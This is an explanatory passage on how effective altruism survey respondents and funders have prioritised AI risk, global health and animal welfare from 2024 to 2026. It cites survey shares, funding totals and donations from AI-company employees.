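The 2024 survey had about 1,850 responses on causes. Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that AI risks had caught up with global health and poverty, which had clearly led in 2015. About 70% of respondents rated each a top or near-top priority. Support for animal welfare had also risen, while biosecurity had lost some ground since 2022. The survey came before most of the events that have moved AI forecasts earlier, so AI might score higher today.

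On average, respondents said the movement should give 37% of its resources to causes that help people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals. The most involved respondents would give 39% to longtermist causes, compared with 30% among the less involved. This could be because they know the arguments better, or because people who disagree tend to leave.

Funding has also shifted towards catastrophic risks, mainly because of one funder, Coefficient Giving. Moore (2026) estimates in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that effective giving organisations directed about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. The share for catastrophic risks, including AI, rose from about 20% to 30%, while global health received about 50% and animal welfare 10%. Excluding Coefficient Giving's funding, the share for catastrophic risks fell from about 20% to 10%, and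 the share for global health rose from 60% to 70%.

Those percentages exaggerate the change among other funders. On Moore's rough figures, their giving to catastrophic risks stayed at about $100 million. The share going to those risks fell because the funders' total giving nearly doubled, largely thanks to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. The figures also leave out some grantmakers that work on AI, because Moore had no reliable totals for them.

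Some smaller funders focus mainly on AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, recommended $34 million in grants in 2025, and *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025) puts AI's share at 86%. But according to a comparison in the discussion of *Historical EA funding data* (2025), funding fell between 2022 and 2024 by 9% for global health, 13% for long-term risks and 23% for animal welfare, so money hasn't simply moved from poverty to AI.

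More recently, money from the AI boom has begun to fund other causes too. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, expecting much more money for such work in future. Patel's appeal for farm animals raised almost $2.5 million, mostly from employees of AI companies. Lewis Bollard, who runs Coefficient's farm animal programme, told Forbes that he had since raised another $40 million in 2026, after he and Patel began holding dinners at AI companies to discuss factory farming. At least some of the people closest to the technology therefore don't think it has made other work pointless, although many of these donors already work on AI and may just want their money to go to something different.
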